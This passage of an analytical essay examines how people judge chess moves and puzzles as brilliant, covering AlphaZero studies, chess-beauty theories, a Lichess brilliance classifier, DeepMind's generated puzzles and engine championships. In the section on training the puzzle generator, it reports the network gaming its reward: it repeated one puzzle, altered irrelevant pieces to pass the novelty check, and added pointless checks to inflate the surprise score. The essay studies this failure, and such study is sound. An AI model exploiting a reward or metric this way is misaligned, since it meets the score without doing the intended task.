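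This is a sensible division of work. AlphaZero could supply strong play for games with no masters or history, where humans would have needed decades to develop it. Kramnik could judge whether the resulting positions were interesting, and a stronger engine couldn't prove him wrong about that. But he was only one judge, and he wasn't neutral about chess without castling, which he had publicly promoted in 2019.

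Human players have tried no-castling chess on a small scale. Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match without castling in December 2019, and in January 2020 a no-castling tournament in Chennai produced a winner in 89% of its games. Comparing that figure with AlphaZero's 839 draws against Stockfish is misleading, because weaker players draw less often under any rules. A fair comparison would use the same players' draw rate when castling is allowed. Even that would show only how often games are decisive, not whether people enjoy them more.

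In a 2025 PNAS study, Schut and colleagues tested whether experts could learn something from AlphaZero that chess players didn't already know. They searched the program's internal calculations for recurring ideas, kept those that seemed absent from human games, and checked that another network could learn them from examples. Four leading grandmasters then chose moves unaided in positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

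That all four grandmasters improved is encouraging but far from conclusive. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. All of them studied AlphaZero's choices, so there was no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped.

The study has an advantage over asking a grandmaster whether a move is beautiful, because the participants had to choose moves in positions they hadn't seen. However, a move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so the grandmasters' improvement shows that they became better at predicting AlphaZero. It shows that they became better at chess only to the extent that AlphaZero's moves were right.

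The same doubt applies to what experts have learned informally from AlphaZero. *A model Grunfeld for White* says that AlphaZero's example made advancing the rook's pawn a common theme in human chess, and that Carlsen has used it a great deal. In *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler recalls an AlphaZero plan he considers exceptionally strong. One move in it took him some time to understand, and none of his engines rated it highly. He may have understood something those engines missed, or he may have trusted AlphaZero because it had so often been right.

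## Which chess moves people call brilliant

The masters who admired moves by Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero rarely explained what made a move beautiful. People have studied that question mostly using games humans played or problems they composed, and their answers help show what a listener can learn from a master's praise.

### Whether a beautiful combination has to work

A combination is a forcing sequence of moves that usually starts with a sacrifice. Many famous ones were played before chess engines existed, and analysts have since found defences that neither player saw. It is unclear whether a combination is still beautiful once such a defence has been found.

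In notes on chess published in 1964, Harold Osborne linked the game's appeal to what he called intellectual beauty. Iqbal and Yaacole (2005), in *Computational Aesthetics and Chess as an Art Form*, compare this to the beauty people find in equations. If the comparison is right, a move's soundness should matter a great deal, because people admire a proof much less once they know one of its steps fails.

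P.N. Humble argued in 1993 that chess is at least a minor art form and that its beauty comes from its being a contest. As Iqbal and Yaacole summarize him, the principles of beauty in chess are essentially elements of effective play, so a player who wants to win need not treat beauty as secondary. C.P. Ravilious replied that composed problems, which are not contests, have more beauty. Iqbal and Yaacole think the two mostly agree. In their view, play must be effective to be beautiful, but effectiveness alone is often not enough.

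However, unlike a flawed proof, an unsound sacrifice can still win the game if the opponent misses the refutation.

In *Secrets of Spectacular Chess*, Levitt and Friedgood (2008) say that Kasparov's win against Veselin Topalov at Wijk aan Zee in 1999 contains probably the greatest combination ever played. Kasparov gave up a rook for a pawn with 24.Rxd4. Topalov took the rook, and Kasparov offered his other one and chased the black king from one end of the board to the other. Later analysis, by engines as well as people, found that Topalov could have moved his king to b6 instead of taking the first rook, with a roughly level game.

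The sacrifice did not win by force, but it wasn't a blunder either. Players have known about the defence for years, and the game is as famous as ever. This may be because people mainly admire the king hunt, which began after Topalov took the rook, when White was winning, or because the defence was hard to find during the game. Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo also kept most of its reputation after professionals refuted it.

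*A discipline masquerading as a game*, an essay on elegance published on Lichess, discusses a milder case from 1912. Edward Lasker sacrificed his queen against George Thomas, drove the black king across the board and mated it on White's back row, although a shorter mate existed. Both lines win, so choosing the longer one did not lower the quality of his play.

Composers are much stricter about mistakes. A chess problem is an invented position with a task, such as forcing mate in three moves, and a study is an invented endgame that White has to win or draw. If a second first move also solves a problem, composers call the problem cooked and consider it flawed, even though the intended solution works. Composers have no opponent to fool and no clock, so there is little reason to forgive their mistakes.

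People therefore seem to require soundness for beauty in composed chess but not in games, where they seem content if a sacrifice was hard to refute. Their praise for a sacrifice in a game is decent evidence that it was hard to refute and weaker evidence that no refutation exists.

### Paradox, depth, geometry and flow

Levitt and Friedgood, both titled players and expert problem solvers, divide chess beauty into four elements. *Chaessthetics* (2011), a post on a London chess club's blog, explains these elements with examples.

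A move is paradoxical if it looks absurd but works. In 1953 Alexander Kotov gave up his queen for a single pawn against Yuri Averbakh and got a winning attack. The term also covers moves that break ordinary rules of good play, such as blocking one's own pawn just before it can become a queen.

A deep move here means one whose purpose becomes clear only after later moves, however long or short the sequence is. In one problem, the king has to go to g8, although g7 and h7 look just as good. The reason becomes clear only at the end, when the king avoids a pin by being on g8.

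Geometry is a pleasing pattern in the way pieces move around the board. When Mark Taimanov beat Karpov in 1977, he offered a knight with check. If Karpov took it with a pawn, Taimanov's rook would move from corner to corner, a1 to a8 to h8, to attack the white king in the fourth corner. In a chess study from Avni in *Aesthetics and Beauty*, White's queen visits all four corners before winning.

Flow is the impression that each move leads naturally to the next and that the sequence has a direction. Levitt and Friedgood give an example from practical play, a rapid game that Karpov won against Vassily Ivanchuk in 1993.

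They print letters beneath composed positions to list the elements they find, in order of prominence. P(D), for instance, means strong paradox and some depth. They don't add the letters up, and they say that exceptional paradox alone might make a study outstanding. They also don't use the letters for positions from games, so the system offers no simple way to score a move by AlphaZero.

The philosopher Peter Millican, a strong correspondence player, objected that a set of elements still needs a theory to explain it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict taste. People can use the list to describe a combination they already like, but not to work out how much geometry makes up for a lack of depth, or why these four qualities please people. John Nunn, who wrote the foreword, was glad the list was loose because he had worried that the book would turn beauty into a formula.

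Nunn also describes two games that shaped his taste. In one, a 1920 game between Edwin Adams and Carlos Torre, White repeatedly offers his queen. Black can never take it, because he needs every piece guarding one square on his back row to prevent mate. Nunn particularly likes that White also has to be careful. If White takes a pawn two moves too early, Black can use the same trick against him.

The other game, Karpov against Wolfgang Unzicker in 1974, has no sacrifice. The two sides' rooks faced each other along the edge of the board, and exchanging them would have made Black's cramped position easy to defend. Karpov blocked the exchange by putting his bishop between the rooks with 24.Ba7, a move Nunn gives two exclamation marks. Black couldn't easily attack the bishop, and White had time to line up his heavy pieces behind it. Before seeing this game, Nunn had thought of quiet maneuvering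 as something to do reluctantly when nothing better was available.

Tastes in chess have changed similarly over the centuries. According to the philosopher James Rachels, players before the eighteenth-century master Philidor saw chess only as a search for sparkling combinations leading to a quick mate. Someone who learned chess from them might have seen nothing to admire in 24.Ba7 or Deep Blue's 37.Be4, so a person's verdict on a quiet machine move depends partly on which games they grew up with.

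### What players choose and what judges reward

In 1977, to avoid relying on his own preferences, the psychologist Stuart Margulies showed strong players pairs of positions and asked them which solution was more beautiful. From their choices he derived eight principles, which Iqbal and Yaacole list. Experts preferred solutions that successfully break the usual rules of thumb, use the weakest piece that can do the job, use all of a piece's power, and rely on one powerful piece instead of several minor ones. They also gave more weight to the critical pieces, liked recognizable themes, and disliked bland, stereotyped play. The eighth principle is that neither strangeness nor difficulty makes a solution beautiful.

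Asking people to choose between two solutions is sensible because they don't have to rate beauty numerically. But it provides little evidence about soundness, because the experts compared only solutions, which work by definition. The principle about breaking rules therefore covers only rule-breaking that succeeds.

The finding on difficulty conflicts with Nunn's pleasure in a combination that required precision. Avni's corner study supports the finding, because he finds the study thrilling even though he says an average club player could solve it very quickly.

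Azlan Iqbal, a computer scientist in Malaysia, built principles of this kind into a program called Chesthetica. It scores three-move mates, in practice from 0 to 5, using formal versions of well-known themes and principles plus a small random element. A later version also covers endgame studies, according to ChessBase's *A computer program to identify beauty in problems and studies*. In *The relevance of universal metrics in relation to human aesthetic perception* (2010), Iqbal reports a good positive correlation between the model's scores and ordinary players' assessments.

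The model did much worse at matching expert judges' scores. Iqbal (2013), in *How Relevant Are Chess Composition Conventions?*, tested it on 145 three-move mates from an album of the best problems of 2001–2003, published under the name of the international chess federation. Three judges had each given every problem between 0 and 4 points. Their totals had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.005).

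The judges also barely agreed with one another, with pairwise correlations of 0.06, −0.04 and 0.12. If they really share so little, even a program that perfectly measured what they have in common would be expected to correlate with their totals at only about 0.36. With 145 problems, chance can shift a correlation by about 0.16 in either direction. The model clearly isn't a perfect measure of what the judges share, but a weaker connection could easily have gone unnoticed.

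The album's selection process probably makes the judges seem to disagree more than they do. The album is meant for highly rated problems, so a problem that one judge disliked needed good marks from the other two. This pushes the judges' marks apart among the accepted problems. They may agree much more on which of the rejected problems were poor.

The album's instructions also told judges to score whether a problem deserved a place, not whether it was beautiful, and to give zero to a problem that completely repeated an earlier one. The model can't detect a lack of originality. Iqbal says that it measures visual appeal, such as sacrifices that lead to an obvious success, while the judges reward something more complicated that fewer people understand. That seems right, but his suggestion that the judges misuse the word "beautiful" is less convincing, because it assumes that the majority of players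 decide what the word means.

Iqbal also tested composers' conventions, such as the rule that the first move of a solution should not give check. Many composers believe that following more conventions makes a problem more beautiful. In sets of computer-made problems, the average beauty score was 2.21 with at least two conventions, 2.27 with three and 2.15 with four. These differences are small, and the sets differed in which conventions they followed as well as how many. The scores also came from the model, so they don't directly measure what people find beautiful.

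*The Digital Synaptic Neural Substrate* (2016) nevertheless calls the model the most reliable way to evaluate beauty in sequences of chess moves, because human experts can't rate thousands of them consistently. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a program's scores are right. Chesthetica both scores and composes problems, and ChessBase's *Chesthetica composes longer mates* acknowledges criticism that its compositions fall short of the best human ones.

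### Predicting two exclamation marks

Zaidi and Guerzhoy took their data from games that Lichess users had annotated, not from an experiment. Lichess lets users publish "studies", which are collections of games and positions with comments. In November 2023 the researchers collected the 624 most popular studies, which contained 8,574 games. Users had marked 820 moves as brilliant with two exclamation marks, in 556 games from 158 studies. Another 1,637 moves had a single exclamation mark, for a good move, and 4,518 had some other mark that didn't mean the move was bad.

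The researchers wanted to use engine data alone to predict which moves had two exclamation marks. They used two neural networks with the same design. Leela's was trained through self-play, while Maia was trained on human games to play the move that a person rated about 1900, roughly a good club player, would choose.

Both networks searched the position before each move five times, covering 10 positions in the first search and ten times more in each later one, up to 100,000. This produced ten search trees per move, each a record of the lines the engine searched. The researchers took 398 measurements from each tree. Some described the predicted chance of winning, whether the tree included the annotated move and whether the engine ranked that move first. Others described the tree's shape, such as how many replies it included at each step and how many moves ahead it went. The researchers expected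 shape to matter because finding a win is more impressive when the only route to it is long and narrow.

Leela tended to give brilliant moves a low chance of winning when it had searched only 10 positions. As it searched more, its estimate for these moves rose and eventually passed its estimate for the other moves. Maia's estimate for brilliant moves started very low and remained well below Leela's even after the longest search. This pattern resembles what Levitt and Friedgood call paradox. It also fits counter-intuitive moves, which look bad in a shallow search but prove good in a deep one.

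The researchers then trained several classifiers, programs that sorted moves into brilliant and not brilliant. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: brilliant moves sorted correctly and other moves sorted correctly. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| Information used | Type of classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia's chance of winning after the longest search | Simple formula | 58% |
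| Leela's chance of winning after the longest search | Simple formula | 61% |
| Both of these | Simple formula | 61% |
| Whether each search ranked the move first | Simple formula | 64% |
| Leela's chance of winning at all five search sizes | Simple formula | 65% |
| Both engines' chances at all five sizes | Simple formula | 68% |
| All measurements | Simple formula | 74% |
| All measurements | Basic neural network | 76% |
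| All measurements | Best neural network | 79% |

Leela's final estimate is the best available guide to whether a move is strong, but it predicts which moves people mark with two exclamation marks only slightly better than chance. Adding the estimates from shorter searches improves the prediction, because they show how the move looks before much calculation. Adding the shape of the search tree improves it further. People who mark a move as brilliant are therefore responding both to its strength and to how hard it is to find or understand.

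A direct test of difficulty gave a much smaller effect. The researchers changed Maia's estimate after each move to a certain loss and left the trained network's other inputs alone. This raised the brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.026 on average. With more than 4,000 moves, that increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the changes had a standard deviation of 0.047, so if they followed a bell curve, the score would have fallen for about three moves in ten. The test also created combinations of measurements that rarely occur in real data, since Maia's other measurements still described a move it hadn't rated as hopeless. The result supports the idea that people admire moves a club player would reject, but the gain from seeing how the estimates develop is better evidence for it.

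Chess.com uses a much simpler rule, which labels good piece sacrifices as brilliant. Zaidi and Guerzhoy object that this leaves out many other kinds of brilliant move and may label some moves wrongly. The rule would leave out Karpov's 24.Ba7, for example, because he sacrificed nothing.

### When brilliant moves are rare

Zaidi and Guerzhoy's best classifier recognizes 71% of the moves that people marked as brilliant and wrongly flags 15% of the others. They report that 83% of the moves it flags are brilliant. This figure assumes that half of all moves are brilliant, but very few are in a real game.

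The table applies the same two error rates to 10,000 moves.

| | Half are brilliant | One in a hundred is brilliant |
|---|---|---|
| Brilliant moves | 5,000 | 100 |
| Brilliant moves flagged | 3,550 | 71 |
| Other moves | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Other moves flagged | 750 | 1,485 |
| Share of flagged moves that are brilliant | 83% | 5% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many ordinary moves that the 15% flagged by mistake far outnumber the brilliant ones. For half of the flagged moves to be brilliant, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.7% of ordinary moves.

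One brilliant move in a hundred is a reasonable guess for games that somebody has annotated enthusiastically. If the 556 games with at least one brilliant move lasted 40 moves a side, slightly under one move in 50 was brilliant. Across all 8,574 games, the rate would be less than one in 800, and at that rate fewer than 1% of the flagged moves would be brilliant.

The 15% figure is uncertain for ordinary play because every move in the comparison group had a favorable or neutral mark, and about half had an exclamation mark. A brilliant move is probably harder to tell from a good one than from a routine recapture, so the classifier might make fewer mistakes on a complete game, though these data don't show how many fewer. The 71% figure is also rough because the test set contained only 76 brilliant moves. A different sample could easily have given a figure ten percentage points higher or lower.

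### What the marks can tell a listener

Margulies found that difficulty doesn't make a solution beautiful, while Zaidi and Guerzhoy found that it helps predict which moves people call brilliant. These findings can both be right, because "brilliant" partly praises the player, who deserves more credit for finding a hard move than an easy one, while "beautiful" can describe the position alone. Zaidi and Guerzhoy accept that philosophers could separate the two words but treat them as closely related in chess. Margulies also asked experts, whereas Zaidi and Guerzhoy relied on anonymous Lichess users, who were probably mostly amateurs. They acknowledge that experts might have different tastes.

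The annotators usually knew who had won and could consult the engine Lichess provides. Some may have copied exclamation marks from books. A famous game can also appear in several Lichess studies, and Zaidi and Guerzhoy don't mention removing repeats, so a few of the classifier's test moves may also have been in its training data.

Deep Blue's 37.Be4 fits the pattern well because the commercial engines of 1997 passed over it. Strong moves that are easy to find don't get exclamation marks, so a machine can play an excellent game without anyone calling it brilliant.

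The classifier predicts praise from engine data, whereas somebody listening to a master hears the praise and wants to know whether the move is good. Zaidi and Guerzhoy's collection can't be used to calculate the reliability ratio defined at the start, because it leaves out moves that users marked as bad and moves with no mark, which would include most weak moves. The moves with two exclamation marks in their data mostly lead to a high chance of winning, but annotators who could check an engine could easily have left the exclamation marks off a sacrifice that failed.

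## Chess puzzles made by a machine to surprise people

Zaidi and Guerzhoy started with moves people had already admired and looked for engine data that set them apart. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead defined surprise in terms of engine data, trained a program to produce chess positions that fit the definition, and then asked people to judge the results. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and a rating study. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports what three well-known experts thought of a selection of the puzzles.

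A chess puzzle is a position in which the solver has to find the one strong move. There is no opponent or game result, so verdicts on puzzles reflect people's taste in positions rather than in games. An engine has checked the solution before anyone sees the puzzle, so a judge's praise adds almost no evidence that the move is sound. The work can still test whether a computer's measure of surprise picks out positions that people enjoy.

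### Turning surprise into a score

Lichess publishes millions of puzzles that its software extracted from users' games. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network on about 4.4 million of them. They wrote each position as a string of characters listing the pieces square by square, and the network learned to predict each character from the ones before it. It can then produce a new position one character at a time. The training data contained no composed problems, so the network learned only what puzzles from ordinary games tend to look like.

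Most positions it produced were not puzzles, so the researchers used Stockfish to test each one. The first test is whether the solution is unique. The researchers convert Stockfish's evaluation into winning chances from −1 to 1, and the best move has to beat the second best by at least 0.5. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026) adopted the same test in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* and give the conversion as 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1, where c is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. If the second-best move leaves the game level, the best move must put the solver about three pawns ahead. For forced mates, a separate rule allows only one line to lead to mate.

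The second test is for counter-intuitiveness. Feng and colleagues ran Stockfish to greater and greater depths and recorded the depth at which it first chose the move it ended up with. They call this the critical depth. Selkee and colleagues write the resulting score as

0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of any captured piece / 9)

where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9. The deduction makes sense because captures are the first moves most players look at. A position passes if it scores more than 0.1. By this formula, a move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish first chooses it at depth 7 or later, while a move that captures a queen needs depth 13. A modern engine reaches either depth in a fraction of a second. Even so, only about 2% of Lichess puzzles pass, because Stockfish finds the solution to most of them almost at once.

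The researchers tuned the weights of 0.8 and 0.1 on positions they chose by hand, some from chess books and some from Lichess or the network's early output. They used 39 surprising positions and 45 unsurprising ones for tuning, and another 41 to test the score. On the test positions, its average precision was 0.74. Ranking every surprising position above every unsurprising one would give 1, and a random order would give about 0.55. The researchers picked this version of the score because it did best on the test positions, so 0.74 probably slightly overstates how well it would do on new ones.

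Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty rating but only 0.02 with popularity among solvers. This suggests that the score measures difficulty better than enjoyment. Few of those puzzles are surprising, though, so the result doesn't settle how people feel about the ones that are.

### How training exploited the score

The network was then trained by reinforcement learning. It generated positions, a program scored them, and training made higher-scoring positions more likely. A position scored +1 if it passed both tests, 0 if it was legal but failed at least one, and −2 if it was illegal.

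Within several hundred training steps, the average reward rose toward 1, meaning nearly every position passed, but nearly all of them were the same puzzle. With further training, the network produced mostly illegal positions.

The collapse happened even though the training included a small bonus for unpredictable output. A larger bonus prevented the collapse, but the network then crowded the board with pieces and produced no puzzles. When the researchers required new positions to differ from earlier ones, the network met the requirement by changing pieces that did not affect the solution, which stayed the same.

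| What training produced | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| The same puzzle repeatedly | A position earned +1 only if it was fairly unpredictable and differed from earlier ones by about six pieces |
| Different positions with the same solution | The first move of the solution also had to differ |
| Extra pieces, such as a second white queen | A position earned nothing if it had more of any piece than a player starts with |
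| Positions unlike those in real games | They penalized the network for drifting from its original output and mixed in 100,000 good Lichess puzzles |

The filter against extra pieces cut the share of generated puzzles with too many pieces of some kind from more than 30% to about 5%. Such positions can be legal, because a pawn can become a second queen, but players rarely meet them and tend not to like them.

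With all the filters in place, the share of the network's positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% of Lichess puzzles. Almost all of the gain came from the second test, which checks whether the solution is counter-intuitive. Only about 20% of the network's positions had a unique solution, roughly the same as before, but about one in eight of those was now counter-intuitive. Nearly every Lichess puzzle has a unique solution, and about one in 44 of those is counter-intuitive.

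Beating Lichess on this measure is less impressive than it sounds, because Lichess never selected its puzzles for surprise and the network had trained on the measure. The network also learned to exploit the measure's flaws. Some positions let the defender give a series of pointless checks, which pushes the solution deeper into Stockfish's search without making it more interesting to a person. Other high-scoring positions required brute calculation or led to very long mates. Players at Google enjoyed many of the network's puzzles, but Feng and colleagues say that puzzles chosen by score alone were less creative than those in chess books.

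The score also missed some things people like. Three well-known mating patterns no longer appeared in the network's puzzles after training. None of the Lichess examples of those patterns had scored high enough to count as counter-intuitive, so training did not reward the network for producing them.

### Eight players rate forty puzzles

Feng and colleagues recruited eight players with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400 to rate forty puzzles, ten from each of four sources. The players rated the puzzles in random order and gave each one 0 to 3 points on five qualities.

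The Lichess set and one set from the trained network each contained the highest-scoring puzzles out of a million. Another set came from a booklet of generated puzzles that people had selected. The last ten puzzles came from books by Amatzia Avni, Levitt and Friedgood, and Tiger Hillarp Persson. All forty passed both engine tests, and the four sets had the same mix of themes, such as sacrifices and promotion to a piece other than a queen.

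| Average rating, 0 to 3 | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Hand-picked booklet | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Trained network, chosen by score | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Lichess, chosen by score | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

The fairest comparison is between the bottom two rows, because the same rule chose both sets. The network's puzzles scored 0.28 to 0.47 higher on creativity, fun and counter-intuitiveness. With eight raters and standard deviations in the study of 0.15 to 0.45, chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. Training on the score seems to have produced puzzles that people liked more but found less realistic.

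The same puzzles rated below the book puzzles on all five qualities. They were nearly as difficult but less fun, as one would expect if the score captures difficulty better than beauty. The claim in the paper's abstract that experts rated the generated puzzles above composed ones is true only of the hand-picked set. Even that set's leads on creativity and counter-intuitiveness are less than a tenth of a point and could easily be chance. Its lead of 0.34 on fun is more convincing.

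The written summary of the results also doesn't match the table. It ranks the network's puzzles above those from Lichess for realism, though they came last in the table, and puts the booklet second for difficulty, though it scored lowest by a narrow margin.

The booklet's ratings measure what the program and several strong players can do together. The researchers generated about 4 million positions, ranked them by score and sorted them by theme, then reviewed the top fifty in each theme with players rated 2200 to 2300. The network therefore relied on other people's judgment, which for a human composer would be part of the skill. The hand-picking is no reason to admire the booklet less, since composers also throw away most of what they try and nobody thinks less of the problems they keep.

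Sorting the puzzles by theme also required human judgment. A program that looked for attacking withdrawals, in which a piece retreats to prepare an attack, flagged a rook that had retreated only to prevent mate. The researchers corrected errors like this but couldn't get the program to detect when a theme was central to a puzzle.

There are two more reasons for caution about the comparison with books. Some book puzzles failed the engine tests, so the ten in the study fit the researchers' definition but were not necessarily the best in the books. The researchers also ran the study themselves, and they thank a group of players both for taking part and for giving feedback in earlier rating tasks that helped direct the work. Some raters may therefore have judged puzzles that their own preferences had helped shape.

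### One puzzle that pleased three experts

Veeriah and colleagues then gave the booklet to Avni, who holds the international master title for chess composition, and to the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. They asked the three experts to choose their favorite puzzles and explain why they liked them. All three praised the same puzzle.

White has rooks on f6 and f7, close to the black king, and a bishop on g5. White's queen is far away on a7 and White's king is exposed, so any slow move risks a long series of checks from Black's queen. McShane (2025) explains in *AI puzzles* why the natural tries fail. After 1.Qa2, Black checks from d4 and keeps checking, and after 1.Qa1, Black's queen takes the bishop.

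The solution is 1.Rg6+. The rook gives check on a square where a pawn can take it and stops protecting the other rook, so Black can take either one. If the pawn takes with 1...hxg6, White plays 2.Qa1, moving the queen six squares down the edge of the board into the corner. The captured rook had been blocking the long diagonal from a1 toward Black's king. The queen can now use that diagonal, and it also guards d4, where Black wanted to give check.

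Black takes the second rook with 2...Kxf7. White checks with 3.Qf6+, the king goes back to g8, and 4.Bh6 threatens mate on g7. Black can stop the mate only by giving up the queen with a check on h4. Taking a pawn with check on move 4 is a tempting mistake that throws away White's win. If Black takes the rook on f7 first, the same position arises.

Avni said that 1.Rg6+ isn't the first move one would consider, and he liked that the queen attacks and defends at once. Sadler enjoyed the geometry and found the queen's retreat very engine-like, the kind of move people miss because it requires looking at the whole board. Using the elements from his book with Friedgood, Levitt found paradox in the sacrifice and geometry in the long queen move, but only limited depth.

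### Where the experts differed

Veeriah and colleagues say that the three experts rarely agreed on the other puzzles, and conclude that beauty in chess is highly subjective. The published favorites are weak evidence for this. The review highlights three or four favorites for each expert, including the one they shared, and even people with similar tastes could easily choose different favorites from the roughly fifty puzzles in the main part of the booklet. Their agreement on 1.Rg6+ is more informative than their lack of agreement elsewhere, because if they had chosen at random, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all three naming the same puzzle.

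Sadler and Avni described different standards. Sadler wanted natural positions that could arise from reasonable play, and lost interest if a complicated solution won only a pawn. Avni wanted a surprising first move with a clever continuation that was neither obvious nor frustratingly hard to find.

One of Levitt's favorites was an endgame in which White takes a pawn instead of a knight. Taking the knight loses, and taking the pawn with the king only draws. Levitt said the position could easily have come from a real game, but it came from evolutionary search, a separate method that starts with an existing position, adds and removes pieces at random, and keeps the versions that score best. Feng and colleagues did not require this method to produce realistic positions, and they say the results often look nothing like expert games. Levitt's praise for this puzzle is therefore evidence that the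 score can identify good puzzles, but not that the trained network can produce them.

Sadler particularly liked a puzzle that begins 1.Rd8 Qxd8 2.exd8=N. White sacrifices a rook, then promotes a pawn to a knight instead of a queen. The knight threatens a smothered mate, in which the king can't escape because its own pieces surround it. Sadler had never seen this kind of mate combined with promotion to a knight. Black can avoid the mate by giving check with a rook, reaching a position that engines rate as winning for White, though White still has to work hard to win.

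Sadler admired the mate most, but White can't force it. He noticed this and called it the only shame. The uniqueness test couldn't catch the problem because it compares the first move with the alternatives, and 1.Rd8 is the best move. A composer would probably have kept revising the puzzle until Black couldn't avoid the mate.

The experts also found some positions trivial and others unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. They wanted more complicated variations and stronger resistance from the defender. Levitt said the generated endgames were "not yet at a prize-winning level" but showed the potential to reach it.

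None of the three judges was entirely independent, which makes their criticism more persuasive than their praise. Feng and colleagues had taken themes and examples of surprise from books by Avni and by Levitt and Friedgood, so two of the judges were seeing a computer apply their own ideas about beauty. Sadler had worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero's games.

TarjeiJS's Chess.com news report, *DeepMind's AI Learns To Create Original Chess Puzzles, Praised By GMs*, puts the praise in its headline and covers the complaints about trivial and unrealistic positions in one sentence. McShane, a grandmaster who writes a chess column for The Spectator, had no part in the project and was less enthusiastic. He found many of the puzzles intriguing but "no match for the work of talented human composers". He chose the 1.Rg6+ puzzle and another of Sadler's favorites, a smothered mate in which White first puts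 a rook where either black rook can take it. The overlap suggests some shared taste, although McShane knew which puzzle had impressed the panel and may have seen Sadler's choices too.

### A second generator in 2026

Selkee and colleagues, most of them at Aalto University in Finland, built a similar generator and released it for anyone to use. The work is only partly independent, because two of the five authors are at DeepMind and also worked on the original. Their main aim was to give users control over the puzzles. A user can ask for a particular theme, set the positions of some pieces, or specify the winning move, and the program fills in the rest of the board.

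They used nearly the same tests and trained the network with reinforcement learning in two separate runs.

| | Unique solution | Counter-intuitive, among those with a unique solution | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 0.93% | 0.41% |
| First run | 38.0% | 2.23% | 0.85% |
| Second run | 66.2% | 0.36% | 0.23% |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.1% | 2.33% | 2.22% |

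The first run doubled the yield, but the solutions became more alike as training went on, until the output collapsed. The researchers kept a version from before the collapse. In the second run, they gave the network randomly chosen parts of a winning move and had it build a position around them. This kept the solutions varied and allowed much longer training. It also produced many more positions with a unique solution and the right theme, but fewer surprising ones than before reinforcement learning.

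Neither run came close to the 2.5% yield that Feng and colleagues reported. This is only weak evidence against the earlier figure, since Selkee and colleagues were not trying to beat it and also rewarded other qualities. The results suggest that the high yield depends on the details of the training, and that the conflict between surprise and variety was not limited to DeepMind's first network. Selkee and colleagues chose their example puzzles by hand for elegance and did not ask players to rate a larger sample. They prefer the second run for practical use because its puzzles are more varied, but it is not yet known whether solvers would enjoy them more.

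## Who watches engine games, and what changes when people know a machine is playing

Chess engines play each other in public around the clock, at a level no human can match, and some people follow the games closely. But many chess fans would rather watch two humans play while an engine evaluates their moves on screen, so the quality of the moves can't be the main attraction for them.

### Two engine championships

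Martin Thoresen started the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in Norway, and the chess news site Chessdom later took it over. McGourty (2017) describes that year's format in *Stockfish & Komodo lead as TCEC Season 10 starts*. Twenty-four engines, all running on the same hardware, each played one game against every other engine, with an hour per side plus ten seconds a move. The best eight went on to a longer stage, and the top two of those played a 100-game final. Games ran one at a time, day and night, each starting as soon as the previous one ended.

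The opening stage had 276 games and took 24 days. With enough computers, the organisers could have played them all in one day, so they presumably spread them out partly for the audience.

Some of TCEC's rules spare viewers the dullest parts of games. After move 40, a game counts as drawn if both engines' evaluations stay within 0.05 pawns of equality for five moves each, with no capture or pawn move. It counts as won if both engines put the same side 6.5 pawns ahead for four moves. This sometimes ends a game just when people are enjoying it. Haworth and Hernandez (2020), in *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, regret that the rule deprived them of about ten interesting moves of one 86-move thriller.

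By 2020 TCEC had five divisions with promotion and relegation, and Haworth and Hernandez cover the season much as sportswriters would. They follow SlowChess, a newcomer that went unbeaten through its first forty games and won promotion three times. Viewers talk in a chat room during the games, and before the final they predicted its score almost exactly.

Chess.com runs a similar event, which it describes on its page *Computer Chess Championship*. The engines play nonstop all year, at various speeds. Some games are Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The screen shows each engine's evaluation and the moves it expects, and viewers can try to guess the next move. Chess.com recommends the championship to people who want the best chess "without regard to the human element", and sometimes makes videos about the most interesting games.

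### Openings chosen to cause trouble

When top engines choose their own openings, all their games are likely to be draws unless one engine has much worse hardware, according to *The future of computer chess tournaments*. The paper reports on the 2023 world computer championships in Valencia, where four engines could use their own opening books. An engine called Jonny ran on a cluster of 100 server processors and still drew every game.

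The speed tournament at the same event is a rough test of what happens when people choose the openings instead. After twelve rounds, all four engines were tied, and most of the decisive games had resulted from technical faults or from operators entering the wrong move. The organisers then added six rounds that started from positions a person had selected. Four of those twelve games were decisive, none because of a fault or an operator's mistake. Twelve games are very few, but the engines and the event were the same, so the openings probably made much of the difference.

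TCEC doesn't let engines use their own opening books. In the first stage in 2017, the organisers set the first two moves for each side, looking for openings that were fair and interesting to watch. But one of the stranger openings led to a draw by repetition on move 9, and McGourty asked whether computers had finally mastered the grandmaster draw.

Three years later, TCEC's Premier Division started from positions eight moves into the game, and the opening books had named authors. The organisers mistakenly used the wrong book for the division's first games, so they added 56 games to the schedule. Haworth and Hernandez still found the share of draws slightly high and promised livelier openings the next season. They aren't detached observers, since Hernandez wrote several of the books himself.

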